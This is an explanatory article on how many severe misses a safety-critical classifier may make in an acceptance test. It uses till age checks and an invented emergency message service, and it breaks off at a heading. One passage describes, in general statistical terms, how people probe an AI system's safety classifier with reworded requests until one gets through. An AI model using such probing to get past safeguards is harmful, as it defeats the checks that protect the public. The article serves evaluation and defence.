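# How many severe misses a classifier may make before it is rejected for a safety-critical job

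## What an acceptance test for a classifier has to decide

A classifier is software that sorts inputs into groups, often just two, such as dangerous and harmless messages, infected and clean blood donations, or shoppers who must show ID and those who need not. Before a classifier is used for a safety-critical job, someone has to decide whether it is good enough, usually by running an acceptance test. The tester runs the classifier on cases with known answers and counts the serious ones it fails to flag. The tester then compares the count with a limit fixed in advance, and choosing that limit is the hard part of designing the test.

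The number of severe misses a test should allow depends on how often the classifier may fail in real use before the harm becomes unacceptable, how many serious cases the test contains, and how the tester chose them. Five misses in a large test can be stronger evidence of a low miss rate than zero in a small one. A classifier that misses none of 20 serious cases could still miss one in eight in use. With 5 misses in 10,000 serious cases, the plausible range ends near one in 1,000, provided those cases resemble what the classifier will meet.

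### Age checks at a till

Shops supply a simple case. At two convenience stores in Scotland, tills from the company MHouse now estimate a shopper's age from a camera image. According to Biometric Update's *Retailers build age checks into checkout systems*, an estimate under 25 pauses the sale until the shopper shows ID or a manager overrides the hold. (Shops in England and Wales may not do this for alcohol. The guidance there, OfDIA's *How digital verification services can be used to support alcohol purchases* (2026), from the UK government's digital identity office, rules out age estimation even as a trial.)

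The software at the till can make two kinds of error, one much worse than the other. If it lets a 16-year-old through, the shop may make an illegal sale. In England, that can lead to a large fine or even prison, and the business can lose its alcohol licence (Central Bedfordshire Council, *Underage sales*). If it stops a 40-year-old, an assistant has to check a driving licence, which takes perhaps a minute. That figure is a guess, because the Home Office had no quantitative data on costs or benefits when it wrote *Digital Identities and Other Technologies for Age Verification in Alcohol Purchases* (2023). *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) bases its testing method on this difference in severity between the two errors.

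The *candidate* is the classifier being considered for the job, at a fixed version and threshold. The *threshold* is the cut-off that turns the software's output into a yes or a no. At the till, it is an estimated age of 25. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, calls this a "challenge age". Services set it well above the legal limit because even the best systems are off by about two and a half years on average for people around 16 to 18.

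A *severe case* is an input that the classifier must flag because leaving it unflagged can cause serious harm. At the till, any under-18 who tries to buy a restricted product is a severe case. A *severe miss* is a severe case that the classifier fails to flag. The *miss rate* is the share of all severe cases met in use that are severe misses, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless inputs that the classifier wrongly flags. Even with a challenge age of 25, failing to flag a 20-year-old is not a miss and flagging one is a false alarm, though shops with a challenge policy may not mind such false alarms.

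Researchers have not agreed on names for these errors. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues call it a Type I error when an under-age buyer passes the age check. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) calls the same event a false positive, because it treats "old enough" as the positive answer. Most writing on machine learning and medicine would call it a false negative.

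The threshold belongs in the definition of the candidate because moving it changes both rates at once. Hanaoka and colleagues work at NIST, the US standards institute, which runs a continuing evaluation of age-estimation software on millions of official photographs. In the August 2025 edition, one algorithm (roc-000) gave these results for a legal limit of 18:

| Challenge age | Minors who get through | Adults whom the software stops |
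|---|---|---|
| 22 | 13.1% | 4.9% |
| 25 | 3.0% | 9.9% |
| 28 | 0.6% | 15.7% |
| 31 | 0.1% | 22.1% |

Both columns are weighted averages over ages, and the first gives younger children less weight. The same software is poor at stopping minors at a challenge age of 22 and good at 31, but at 31 more than a fifth of adults have to show ID. A test result for one threshold therefore does not apply to another. The choice of software matters just as much. At a challenge age of 25, the best algorithms in that edition let through 0.3 percent of minors, and the worst let through 29.3 percent.

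Calculating any of these rates requires a *reference label*, the answer that the tester treats as correct when scoring the candidate. For a shopper, this is the age on record, which may be wrong. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues found a photograph of a man whose record gave his age as six, while human judges put him at almost 43 on average. Any sensible classifier would classify him as an adult, and this would be scored as a "severe miss". One such error barely matters in an average over hundreds of faces, but it decides the outcome of a test that allows no misses. Age is an easy case because a true answer exists. Whether a message is dangerous is often a matter of judgement, and two careful people may disagree.

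### Why overall accuracy is the wrong number

Accuracy, the share of all inputs that the classifier gets right, is the figure that people most often quote. For rare severe cases it is close to useless. Suppose 100,000 shoppers buy restricted goods and 100 of them are under 18. Someone installs a till that never flags anybody:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 18 | 0 | 100 (severe misses) | 100 |
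| 18 or over | 0 (false alarms) | 99,900 | 99,900 |

The till is right about 99,900 shoppers out of 100,000, so its accuracy is 99.9 percent. Its miss rate is 100 percent.

A second till catches 99 of the 100 minors but wrongly stops 5 percent of the adults, which makes 4,995 false alarms and lowers its accuracy to 95.0 percent. Anyone who ranked the two tills by accuracy would choose the first and let through a hundred times as many minors. Adults outnumber minors by 999 to 1 in this shop, so accuracy depends almost entirely on how the till treats adults. Calculating a separate error rate for each row of the table avoids this problem, because the miss rate uses only the top row and the false alarm rate only the bottom row.

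Learning methods tend to reach a low overall error rate by doing worse on rare situations in exchange for doing better on common ones, even when nobody intends this. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes this pattern and concludes that current machine-learning components fall short of safety-critical standards partly because the statistics they rest on discount rare events. Severe cases are usually rare, so a good overall score is least informative about them.

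### Twenty cases and no miss

Even in the top row of the table, the tester sees only how many misses occurred in a sample. The miss rate that matters is the one in use, over all the minors who will ever stand at that till, and nobody observes it directly.

Suppose the tester shows the candidate 20 under-age faces, and it flags all 20. The observed share of misses is zero. How bad could the candidate still be? If it missed 5 percent of all minors, it would have a 95 percent chance of catching each one, and a 36 percent chance of catching 20 in a row. So a clean result would be no surprise. With a miss rate of 10 percent the chance of a clean result drops to 12 percent, and with a miss rate of 13.9 percent it drops to 5 percent. By convention testers usually draw the line there. They call 13.9 percent the *upper bound* at 95 percent confidence, meaning the highest miss rate still compatible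 with the result. (The same arithmetic, run backwards, gives the number of cases needed for a stricter bound.)

The 95 percent describes how reliable the method is over many tests. If a tester uses the method repeatedly, on candidates of any quality, the bound will be too low in at most about 5 tests in 100. That guarantee is useful, but it does not mean that this candidate has a 95 percent chance of having a miss rate below 13.9 percent.

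That chance depends on the mix of good and bad candidates. If vendors bring 100 candidates, of which 90 miss 15 percent of minors and ten miss 1 percent, then on average three or four of the bad ones and about eight of the good ones will get through 20 faces without a miss. Roughly three in ten of the clean results then come from bad candidates. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues define confidence as a lower bound on the probability that the claim about reliability is correct. That definition holds over a long run of tests, but it makes this misreading easy when there is only one.

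The bound also assumes that the 20 faces are a fair draw from the *operating mix*, the kinds and proportions of inputs that the classifier will meet in use. Age estimation shows how much this can matter. With a challenge age of 25, one of the best algorithms in the evaluation by Hanaoka and colleagues (idemia-002) let through 0.1 percent of 14-year-olds, 0.5 percent of 15-year-olds, 0.8 percent of 16-year-olds and 1.9 percent of 17-year-olds. A test set with equal numbers of each would put the miss rate near 0.8 percent. If the minors who actually try to buy are nearly all 17, the rate at the till is more than twice that, although neither the software nor the threshold has changed. (The lowest figure in the May 2026 update, apparently also for 17-year-olds, was 1.7 percent, plus or minus 1.0 points, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy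 gains*.)

Hanaoka and colleagues advise anyone who tests a working system to use the ages and sexes in the proportions that it will face. Matching those proportions is not enough. The researchers also found more misses on lower-quality photographs, and they did not measure the effect of cosmetics or disguise. A 16-year-old who wants to buy vodka has a reason to look older, but a set of twenty passport-style portraits of teenagers includes nobody who was trying to. More portraits of the same kind would tighten the bound on the miss rate for such portraits, but would not bound the rate for teenagers who try to look older.

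### Three verdicts, and two ways to get them wrong

Manufacturers faced this problem long before software developers did. A buyer who receives a large lot of parts inspects a sample and rejects the lot if more than a set number are defective. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* describes the standard plans. In the simplest, the inspector takes one sample and either accepts or rejects the lot. Others allow a third outcome, no decision, in which case the inspector draws another sample and combines the results.

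A classifier test needs the third outcome as well. Say the shop can live with a miss rate of 1 percent, and the tester has 20 severe cases:

- With no misses, the verdict is *not enough evidence*, since rates up to 13.9 percent remain compatible with the result.
- With one miss it is still *not enough evidence*. A candidate with a miss rate of exactly 1 percent would show at least one miss in 18 percent of such tests.
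- With three misses the verdict is *reject*. At a miss rate of 1 percent, that many would turn up about once in 1,000 tests.

*Accept* is not on the list because twenty cases can be enough to reject a classifier for this job, but no result on them is enough to accept one. Both "reject" and "not enough evidence" keep the classifier away from the till for now, so people tend to treat them as the same. But after a "reject" the shop needs to look for another classifier, whereas after "not enough evidence" it needs to look for more test cases.

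Any rule the shop adopts can accept a bad candidate, which quality control calls the consumer's risk, or reject a good one, the producer's risk. NIST gives typical values from 0.2 down to 0.01 for each. Suppose the shop accepts any candidate with no misses in 20 cases. A candidate that misses 5 percent of minors, five times the tolerable rate, passes 36 percent of the time. One that misses 0.5 percent, half the tolerable rate, fails about 10 percent of the time. If the shop allows one miss, the good candidate almost always passes, but the bad one passes 74 percent of the time. At a fixed test size, changing the number of *allowed misses* (the largest number with which a candidate still passes) lowers one risk but raises the other. To reduce both, the tester needs more cases.

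Both errors matter for safety. A shop that wrongly rejects a good classifier stays open and keeps relying on whatever it had before, perhaps a tired assistant who misses more teenagers than the software would have.

The discussion so far has taken the 1 percent figure as given. For age estimation, at least, it is not clear where such a figure should come from. Hanaoka and colleagues set no minimum accuracy because different applications have different requirements, and POST's 2026 briefing lists what level of accuracy would be sufficient among the questions still open for Parliament.

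## Setting the rate of severe misses that can be tolerated

The usual way to find a tolerable miss rate is to start from the harm and work backwards. Someone decides how many severe cases may get past the whole system in a year, and the miss rate follows from this formula:

*severe cases left uncaught per year = severe cases per year × miss rate × share of misses that no later safeguard catches*

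The worked numbers from here on come from an invented example, the *message service*. The service receives 2 million messages a year from the public. About 2,000 of them report an immediate danger to someone's life, and the classifier has to flag those so that staff read them at once. Half of any misses are caught some other way, perhaps because a neighbour phones or the sender writes again. The managers will accept at most 5 uncaught cases a year.

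With those figures, 5 = 2,000 × miss rate × 0.5, so the *tolerable miss rate* is 0.5 percent. A classifier at that limit misses 10 of the 2,000 messages in a typical year, and five of those ten people get no help in time.

The managers also have to say whether 5 is an average or a ceiling. With an average of 5, the count would exceed 5 by chance in about 38 percent of years. If they wanted to stay at or below 5 in 19 years out of 20, the average would have to be about 2.6, and the tolerable miss rate would drop to 0.26 percent. The message service treats 5 as an average, so its tolerable miss rate stays at 0.5 percent.

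### Which input moves the answer most

Changing one input at a time gives these results:

| Change to the message service | Tolerable miss rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5% |
| 1,000 severe cases a year | 1% |
| 4,000 severe cases a year | 0.25% |
| 1 uncaught case accepted a year | 0.1% |
| 10 uncaught cases accepted a year | 1% |
| Later safeguards catch no misses | 0.25% |
| Later safeguards catch 90% of misses | 2.5% |
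| Later safeguards catch 99% of misses | 25% |

Doubling the number of severe cases halves the tolerable miss rate, and doubling the accepted harm doubles it. The total number of messages, 2 million, does not affect it. Assumptions about the later safeguards can change it much more. Someone who believes that these safeguards catch 99 percent of misses, rather than half, can justify a miss rate fifty times higher.

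That belief is also the hardest input to check. The share has to refer to the messages the classifier misses. These are likely to be odd ones, written in slang or as a bitter joke, and a tired member of staff may misread them too. If the other routes catch half of all severe cases but only a fifth of the ones the classifier missed, the tolerable miss rate is 0.31 percent.

Engineers who design emergency shutdown systems use the same formula. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, multiplies the rate of demands (occasions on which the safety system has to act) by the probability of failure on demand. In one of her examples, the pressure in a tank would exceed its design limit once in five years, and the tolerable frequency is once in 10,000 years. The safeguards must therefore cut the frequency by a factor of 2,000. A single device that fails once in 2,000 demands would be enough, as would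 one that fails once in 100 backed by a different one that fails once in 20. Multiplying the two devices' failure probabilities works only if a fault in one device does not affect the other.

A classifier's miss rate can be used directly in this scheme. In *Failure On Demand Analysis in the Case of Score Based Binary Classifiers*, Günther and Liggesmeyer (2023) treat a misclassified case as a failure on demand and estimate an upper limit on its probability. Engineers can use that limit in a safety analysis of the whole system. Günther and Liggesmeyer test the method on breast cancer data.

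A system with strong backup can have a looser target. In *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, Littlewood and Wright (1997) describe software for shutting down a nuclear reactor, with a design target of one failure in 1,000 demands. They call this target comparatively modest because several other defences stood behind the software, most notably a simple secondary system that used no software. Demands on such a system are also likely to be far apart. The message service faces 2,000 demands a year, so a classifier that just met the reactor target would still miss two people a year.

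### Safety levels in other industries

The tolerable rate could be taken from a published standard such as IEC 61508, a general international standard for electronic safety systems. It has four "safety integrity levels", each ten times stricter than the one below. For a safety function that has to act less than once a year, level 1 covers failure probabilities between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 per demand, and level 4 covers those between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. The message service's 0.5 percent would fall in level 2 on that scale.

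But the message service gets more than five demands a day, and for such functions the standard limits dangerous failures per hour. Even level 1 requires fewer than one in 100,000 hours, or about one in 11 years. Ten misses a year is more than a hundred times that limit, so a 0.5 percent miss rate that may look acceptable per demand is too high for any level when measured per hour.

The standard does not fit a trained classifier well. According to Lundteigen, the current edition, from 2010, does not permit AI in safety functions, although a 2024 technical report from the standards bodies outlines some possible approaches. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, writes that the standard's numbers apply to complete safety functions, including hardware, and that it sets none for software alone.

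Aviation regulators derived their best-known limit from accident rates. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes how. In the 1960s, British officials certifying Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that failures in aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. They therefore set a limit of one per 10 million flight hours for all the systems together. Checking every hazard against a shared total was impractical, so the officials assumed that the systems could cause a catastrophe in at most 100 ways and gave each an equal share of the limit, one per billion flight hours.

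Regulators still use that figure, though it rests on a rough estimate and a convenient assumption. The FAA keeps it because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service. The FAA also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however improbable the failure, and it does not accept a calculated probability of one in a billion if experience indicates that the event can happen.

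Extending this to machine learning takes an extra step, because aviation guidelines by design set no failure probabilities for conventional software and rely on rigorous development instead. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) gives the example of a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "no entry" sign. Pai rates a failed warning as minor because the pilot is the main safeguard. The safety analysis allows the sign detector to miss at most 2 signs in 10,000 taxi operations.

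The detector processes 12 successive images of each sign and confirms the sign if it detects it in at least 6 of them. It therefore misses a sign only when it fails on 7 or more images. If it fails on 10 percent of images, and the failures are independent, that happens about 5 times in 100,000, well within the limit for the system. A model that misses the sign in 10 percent of images can therefore meet a strict limit on the system as a whole.

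This calculation depends almost entirely on the assumption that misses are independent, but 12 images of one sign in the same bank of fog have a lot in common. In the extreme case, where the detector sees the sign in all 12 images or in none, it would miss one sign in ten, which is 500 times the tolerated rate.

Aviation regulators have not settled how to handle such systems. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and a further draft of its guidance in June 2026. In a paper for a conference that September, the agency wrote that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations" (EASA, 2026).

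### Grading severity before the test

Dividing failures into grades keeps the strictest limits for the worst ones. The FAA uses five:

| Class | Effect on passengers and others outside the flight crew | Allowed probability per flight hour, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |
| Minor | Physical discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
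| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths | 1 in a billion |

Aviation's severity classes depend on what happens to the aircraft and the people in it. A classifier's errors should also be classed by their consequences. If a message about a suicide attempt scores just below the threshold, nobody reads it in time, and the person is no better off than if it had scored zero.

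The message service could assign its top grade to immediate danger to life and the next grade down to threats that leave several days to act. Only a top-grade miss should be enough on its own to reject a candidate. A good candidate might miss 0.1 percent of top-grade messages and 5 percent of lower-grade ones. If it is tested on 100 of each, it has a 90 percent chance of missing no top-grade messages but less than a 1 percent chance of missing no lower-grade ones. If one miss in either grade meant rejection, almost every candidate would fail, and the staff would soon learn to override the rule. Lower-grade misses can have their own, looser limit.

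The team has to write down the severity grading before anyone sees the results. Suppose a test allows 2 severe misses and the candidate makes 4. The team rereads the four messages and decides that in two of them the danger was "not really immediate", so the candidate passes. Both decisions may be defensible, but nobody rereads the messages the candidate caught, some of which were just as doubtful, so the regrading can only remove misses.

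A written rule for doubtful cases helps. When one event gets different grades for injury, pollution and financial loss, the convention Lundteigen describes is to use the most severe grade. It also helps if two people grade the same messages separately. If they disagree on 10 of 100 messages, whether a classifier meets a limit of 2 misses depends mostly on who did the grading. The National Academies recommend something similar for safety requirements in general, where several teams write the requirements independently and good agreement is a sign that they are valid.

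### The false alarm budget

A classifier that flags every message misses nothing, so a limit on misses needs to be paired with a limit on false alarms. At the message service, 1,998,000 messages a year are not severe. A false alarm rate of 1 percent would produce about 20,000 false alarms a year against 2,000 real cases, so only about one flag in eleven would be real. If a member of staff needs five minutes per flag, checking them all would take about 1,800 hours a year, roughly one full-time job. At a false alarm rate of 10 percent, it would take more than nine full-time jobs, and only about one flag in a hundred would be real.

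Too many false alarms can lead to severe misses as well as take up staff time. People who read a hundred false alarms for every real one start to skim. If they wrongly dismiss 1 percent of the real flags, that is another 20 cases a year. Even if other routes catch half of them, the remaining 10 are twice what the managers agreed to accept.

The balance between the two errors implies a threshold. Suppose the classifier gives each message a probability *p* of being severe, and one miss is as bad as *R* false alarms. Leaving the message unflagged has an expected cost of *p* × *R*, and flagging it has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Flagging is the better choice whenever

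*p* > 1 / (1 + *R*)

If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the service should flag anything with a probability above about 0.1 percent. A threshold of 50 percent, a common default, implies that missing a person in danger is no worse than making someone read a harmless message. *R* should allow for later safeguards. If an uncaught case is as bad as 2,000 false alarms and other routes catch half the misses, *R* is 1,000.

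This works only if the probabilities are accurate, so that about one in 1,000 of the messages the classifier scores at 0.1 percent is severe. The National Academies note that adjusting the scores to make them accurate takes comparatively little data, but that the data must closely resemble the data the classifier will process in use. Checking probabilities this low is laborious, because 10,000 such messages would contain only about ten severe ones.

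At the threshold implied by the cost ratio, the miss rate may exceed 0.5 percent. If so, the managers can lower the threshold and pay for more reading, improve the later safeguards, or reject the candidate.

### The objection that harms have no price

Many people will object to setting a tolerable rate of severe misses. They will say that a life can't be weighed against a number of false alarms, and that a public service has no business deciding that five people a year may go without help. Safety engineers know this difficulty, and Lundteigen writes that setting any such limit "indirectly implies that some deaths or harm are acceptable".

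The standard reply is that every acceptance rule implies a rate. Suppose the managers refuse to name a figure and instead require a clean result on 100 severe messages. A classifier that misses 3 percent of severe messages would have about a 5 percent chance of passing. At the message service, it would miss 60 a year, 30 of them uncaught. The managers' rule can therefore let through a classifier with six times the miss rate they were ashamed to specify. Refusing every classifier also implies a rate, which is the miss rate of the staff working alone.

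The same goes for reading time. Suppose a lower threshold would cut the miss rate from 0.5 to 0.25 percent and raise the false alarm rate from 1 to 2 percent. Each year, the service would catch 5 more severe messages, 2.5 of which would otherwise have been missed, and raise 20,000 more false alarms. Staff would spend about 670 hours reading for each person helped. If the managers reject this change, they have set an upper limit on the reading time they will accept per person helped.

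The reply is right that a rate is unavoidable. It does not show that 5 is the right number, or that the managers are the right people to choose it, since the people who will bear the misses had no say. Treating the limit as a ceiling and continuing to reduce the harm below it would meet part of the objection. British safety law has a principle of this kind, "as low as reasonably practicable". Even when a risk is below the level that is never acceptable, the operator must keep reducing it until the cost of further improvements is grossly disproportionate to their benefit. On that principle, if 670 hours of reading would save a life, the operator could not refuse them just because the classifier already meets the 0.5 percent limit.

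### When people search for the misses

A yearly miss rate makes sense for the message service because people in danger want to be noticed and do not choose their words to get past the classifier. It makes less sense for a classifier that screens requests for an AI system's help with building a weapon, since people may word those requests to avoid detection.

As the age checks showed, a miss rate depends on the mix of inputs as well as on the classifier. Pai points out that a model that no longer learns gives the same answer to the same input every time. If the classifier misses one wording in a million and people use that wording once a year, it hardly affects the rate. Once somebody discovers the wording and posts it online, it may make up most of the dangerous requests, and the classifier will miss every request that uses it.

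Ladkin gives the example of conventional programs in which a particular combination of inputs switches on a maintenance mode that disables the safety function. The combination may never appear in years of operating records, so the statistics look excellent. But an insider who knows the combination can make the program fail almost continually.

Finding such an input may not take long. If every new wording had an independent 0.5 percent chance of getting through, a person would have a 50 percent chance of success after 139 attempts and a 95 percent chance after about 600. A script can make 600 attempts in minutes. Real attackers, and the red teams that developers hire to attack their systems, also learn from each refusal.

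The formula at the start of this section then has no stable miss rate to use, because the rate depends on how hard people try to get past the classifier and how freely they share what they find. Its managers have to set limits on other things, such as how many hours a skilled attacker needs to find a working input, how soon the service detects hundreds of failed attempts from one account, and how much harm a single success can do before someone closes the gap.

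## How many misses to allow for a given number of test cases

Nobody is trying to get past the message service's classifier, so its limit of 0.5 percent holds, and a tester can work out how many severe cases are needed to check it. The arithmetic is that of the 20 under-age faces, run backwards. A candidate exactly at the limit has a chance of 0.995 to the power *n* of a clean result on *n* severe cases, and the tester wants that chance to be at most 5 percent. (A worse candidate will have a smaller chance still.) Solving for *n* gives the size of the test. For any confidence and any tolerable miss rate,

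*n* = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − tolerable miss rate)

where ln is the natural logarithm. At 95 percent confidence and 0.5 percent, *n* comes to 597.6, so the test needs 598 severe cases with no miss. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues use the same formula to size their sets of under-age faces, and round this one up to 600.

A classifier must pass roughly 3/*p* test cases without a miss to show with 95 percent confidence that its miss rate is below *p*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It holds for small *p* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. Conversely, if a classifier has no misses on *n* cases, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 3/*n*. For 99 percent confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, the multiplier that Ladkin gives in his tables for safety software.

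Nuclear engineers put the computer system that shuts down the reactor at England's Sizewell B power station through 5,000 simulated demands, to support a claim of at most one failure per 1,000 demands (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016, *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*). Completing 5,000 demands without a failure supports that claim with 99.3 percent confidence.

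Only severe cases count towards *n*. The message service receives 598 severe messages in about three and a half months, among roughly 600,000 others.

### Allowing a miss or two

If the test allows *c* misses, a candidate at the limit can pass by missing none, or one, or any number up to *c*. The tester adds up those chances and looks for the smallest *n* that keeps the total at or below 5 percent:

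*P*(0 misses) + *P*(1 miss) + … + *P*(*c* misses) ≤ 1 − confidence

The chance of exactly *k* misses is C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), where *p* is the tolerable miss rate and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick which *k* of the *n* cases go wrong. With *c* = 0 this reduces to the formula above. At 95 percent confidence it gives these test sizes:

| Allowed misses | Tolerable rate 5% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
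|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 598 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 947 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 1,258 | 6,294 |
| 3 | 153 | 773 | 1,549 | 7,752 |

The rule of three extends to the other rows, with 4.7, 6.3 and 7.8 in place of 3.

For every entry in a column, a candidate whose miss rate is at the limit has at most a 5 percent chance of passing. Allowing no misses in 598 cases is as strict for a candidate at 0.5 percent as allowing two in 1,258, although many people assume that a zero-miss rule must be the strictest. The zero-miss rule gives the same guarantee with the fewest test cases.

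The larger tests are less likely to reject good candidates. Suppose a candidate misses 0.1 percent of severe messages, a fifth of the acceptable rate. The zero-miss test rejects it 45 percent of the time. The test with one allowed miss rejects it 24 percent of the time, with two 13 percent, and with three 7 percent. For the message service, going from 598 cases to 1,258 means collecting severe messages for about four more months. That is probably too long if a wrongful rejection only means calling the next vendor, but it may be worthwhile if a wrongful rejection means another year of tired staff reading everything.

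Allowing a miss is legitimate only if the tester planned the larger test from the start. If a team plans 598 cases, sees one miss and then adds 349 more to reach 947, a classifier whose true miss rate is exactly at the limit has a 7.6 percent chance of passing instead of the intended 5 percent.

Ivrissimtzis and colleagues accept that allowing a few failures is legitimate but advise against it for age checks, where testing is cheap and easy to repeat. They argue that an allowed miss is ambiguous because it may be either a deliberate trade of a few more misses for far fewer false alarms or an allowance for bad test cases, such as a blurred photograph. That is a fair criticism of how people often choose the number, but luck is another reason to allow misses. Even with perfect photographs and labels, a candidate that misses one case in 1,000 will sometimes miss one in the test.

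Solving the condition for the miss rate gives the upper bound after a test with misses. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested several models that screen messages for AI systems on 1,100 harmful medical questions. Llama-Guard-3-1B, a small open model from Meta, blocked 1,085 of them. Its 15 misses give a miss rate of 1.4 percent, with an upper bound of 2.1 percent for questions like these. A service that could tolerate a 2.5 percent miss rate would accept that result, but the message service would reject it. OpenAI's moderation model blocked only 506 of the harmful questions, but it wrongly blocked just 2 out of 1,000 harmless clinical questions, compared with Llama Guard's 74.

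### Choosing the threshold from the test cases

Ivrissimtzis and colleagues use the test to set the candidate's threshold, which was fixed in advance in the cases so far. They run the software on the under-age faces, set the threshold just above the highest age it estimates for any of them, and then measure how many adults it would stop. Every candidate passes with no misses, but may have to stop more adults to do so. In a simulation with 600 under-age faces the threshold was 26.9 years, compared with 25.1 years in another with 1,500, because the smaller set happened to contain one outlier.

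The researchers warn that choosing the threshold after the test could make the software look more reliable than it is. With one classifier and one set of randomly drawn cases, however, the tester can choose it afterward without weakening the guarantee. If the threshold is set just far enough to catch the hardest of 598 cases, the chance that the true miss rate exceeds 0.5 percent is 0.995 to the power 598, the same 5 percent as before. But this method never rejects a classifier for its misses, because a poor one ends up with a threshold at which it flags almost everything, and only the limit on false alarms can then rule it out.

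Good candidates can also fail when there are too few severe test cases. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) tried 23 AI models as judges of whether an instruction to an AI agent broke its rules. Ray had 35 violations, used half at a time to set the threshold, and aimed for an average miss rate of at most 5 percent. For all 23 judges, the only threshold guaranteed to meet that target was the one that blocks everything. Half of 35 is 17 or 18, and a threshold that only just catches all 18 cases will still miss about one future case in 19, or 5.3 percent. With so few examples, no judge, however good, could have guaranteed the target without blocking everything.

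### The acceptance curve

A single figure for the guarantee leaves out most of what a test does, so quality engineers draw an operating characteristic curve, which plots the chance that the test accepts a candidate against the candidate's true miss rate. The curve starts at 100 percent for a candidate that never misses and falls towards zero as the miss rate rises.

An ideal test would accept every candidate below 0.5 percent and reject every one above it, so its line would run flat and then drop like a cliff. No finite test does that. These are points on the curves of three tests that the message service might use:

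| True miss rate | 598 cases, no miss | 1,258 cases, up to 2 | 1,829 cases, up to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 74% | 97% | over 99% |
| 0.1% | 55% | 87% | 96% |
| 0.2% | 30% | 54% | 70% |
| 0.3% | 17% | 27% | 36% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1% | 0.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The tester designed the three curves to meet at 0.5 percent. The larger tests have higher and steeper curves to the left of that point. The test with 1,829 cases keeps both risks below 5 percent if "good" means a miss rate of 0.1 percent. It would use up eleven months of severe messages.

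The candidate in the 0.3 percent row comfortably meets the managers' requirement, yet even the largest of these tests rejects it about two times in three. A test that usually rejects candidates just above the limit will also often reject those just below it. To have a 90 percent chance of passing the zero-miss test, a vendor needs a true miss rate of about 1 in 5,700, which is about 28 times lower than the limit.

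*Performance Assessment of Near-Perfect Machines* (Haralick, 1989) examines this conflict between buyer and seller for machines that inspect parts or read documents. It shows that accepting a machine whenever its error rate in the test is no higher than the specification gives the buyer only weak assurance. If the specification is one error in 10,000 and the machine makes two or fewer errors in 20,000 trials, the chance that it really meets the specification is only 59 percent.

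Haralick proposed setting the number of allowed misses so that the share of accepted machines that are bad equals the share of good machines that the test rejects. His rule multiplies the number of cases by the maximum acceptable miss rate and subtracts one. With 2,000 severe messages and a limit of 0.5 percent, that allows 9 misses. One in eight accepted candidates would be over the limit, and a candidate exactly at the limit would pass 46 percent of the time. The 95 percent rule would allow only 4 misses on the same messages. Giving the seller's interests equal weight may suit a factory buying a parts inspector, but it is hard to defend when a miss means that someone gets no help.

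To calculate the chance that an accepted machine is good, Haralick had to assume how common each error rate is among machines, and he treated every rate from zero up to some ceiling as equally likely. A buyer who knows that most vendors' products are poor should expect a lower chance than Haralick calculated.

### Stopping early

The tester can stop early and reject the classifier, without affecting the guarantee, once it has missed more cases than the rule allows. That means the first miss if the rule allows none in 598 cases, or the third if the rule allows two.

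Stopping early to accept a candidate takes more care. The statistician Abraham Wald developed a safe method in the 1940s, called the sequential probability ratio test. The tester chooses a good miss rate and an unacceptable one, which for the message service could be 0.1 and 0.5 percent. After every case, the tester calculates how many times more probable the results so far would be at 0.5 percent than at 0.1 percent. Each miss multiplies this ratio by 5, and each severe case the candidate catches multiplies it by 0.995/0.999, or about 0.996. To keep the risks of rejecting a good candidate and accepting an unacceptable one near 5 percent each, the tester rejects when the ratio reaches 19, accepts when it falls to 1/19, and continues testing while it is between the two.

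A candidate with no misses passes after 734 cases. With one miss it needs 1,137 cases, and with two it needs 1,539. It is rejected if it makes a second miss within the first 70 cases or a third within the first 472. A candidate that misses 5 percent of severe messages has an 87 percent chance of being rejected within those 70 cases.

By Wald's approximations, the sequential test takes about 1,100 cases on average for a candidate with a miss rate of 0.1 percent and about 650 for one at 0.5 percent. A fixed test with similar risks always takes 1,829. But a candidate whose rate is between those two can, by chance, need more cases than the fixed test. A candidate with no misses also needs more than 598 cases to pass, because the sequential test lets candidates continue after a miss.

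The figures for fixed tests don't hold if the tester stops as soon as one of them looks good. Suppose someone recalculates the upper bound after every message and stops when it drops below 0.5 percent. The candidate then passes if it has no misses after 598 messages, one after 947, two after 1,258, or three after 1,549. Each of those rules on its own gives a candidate whose true miss rate is 0.5 percent a 5 percent chance of passing. Together they give it about an 11 percent chance, which keeps rising the longer the tester continues. Wald's boundaries are further out than the ordinary ones because the tester checks so often.

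### When the cases are not independent

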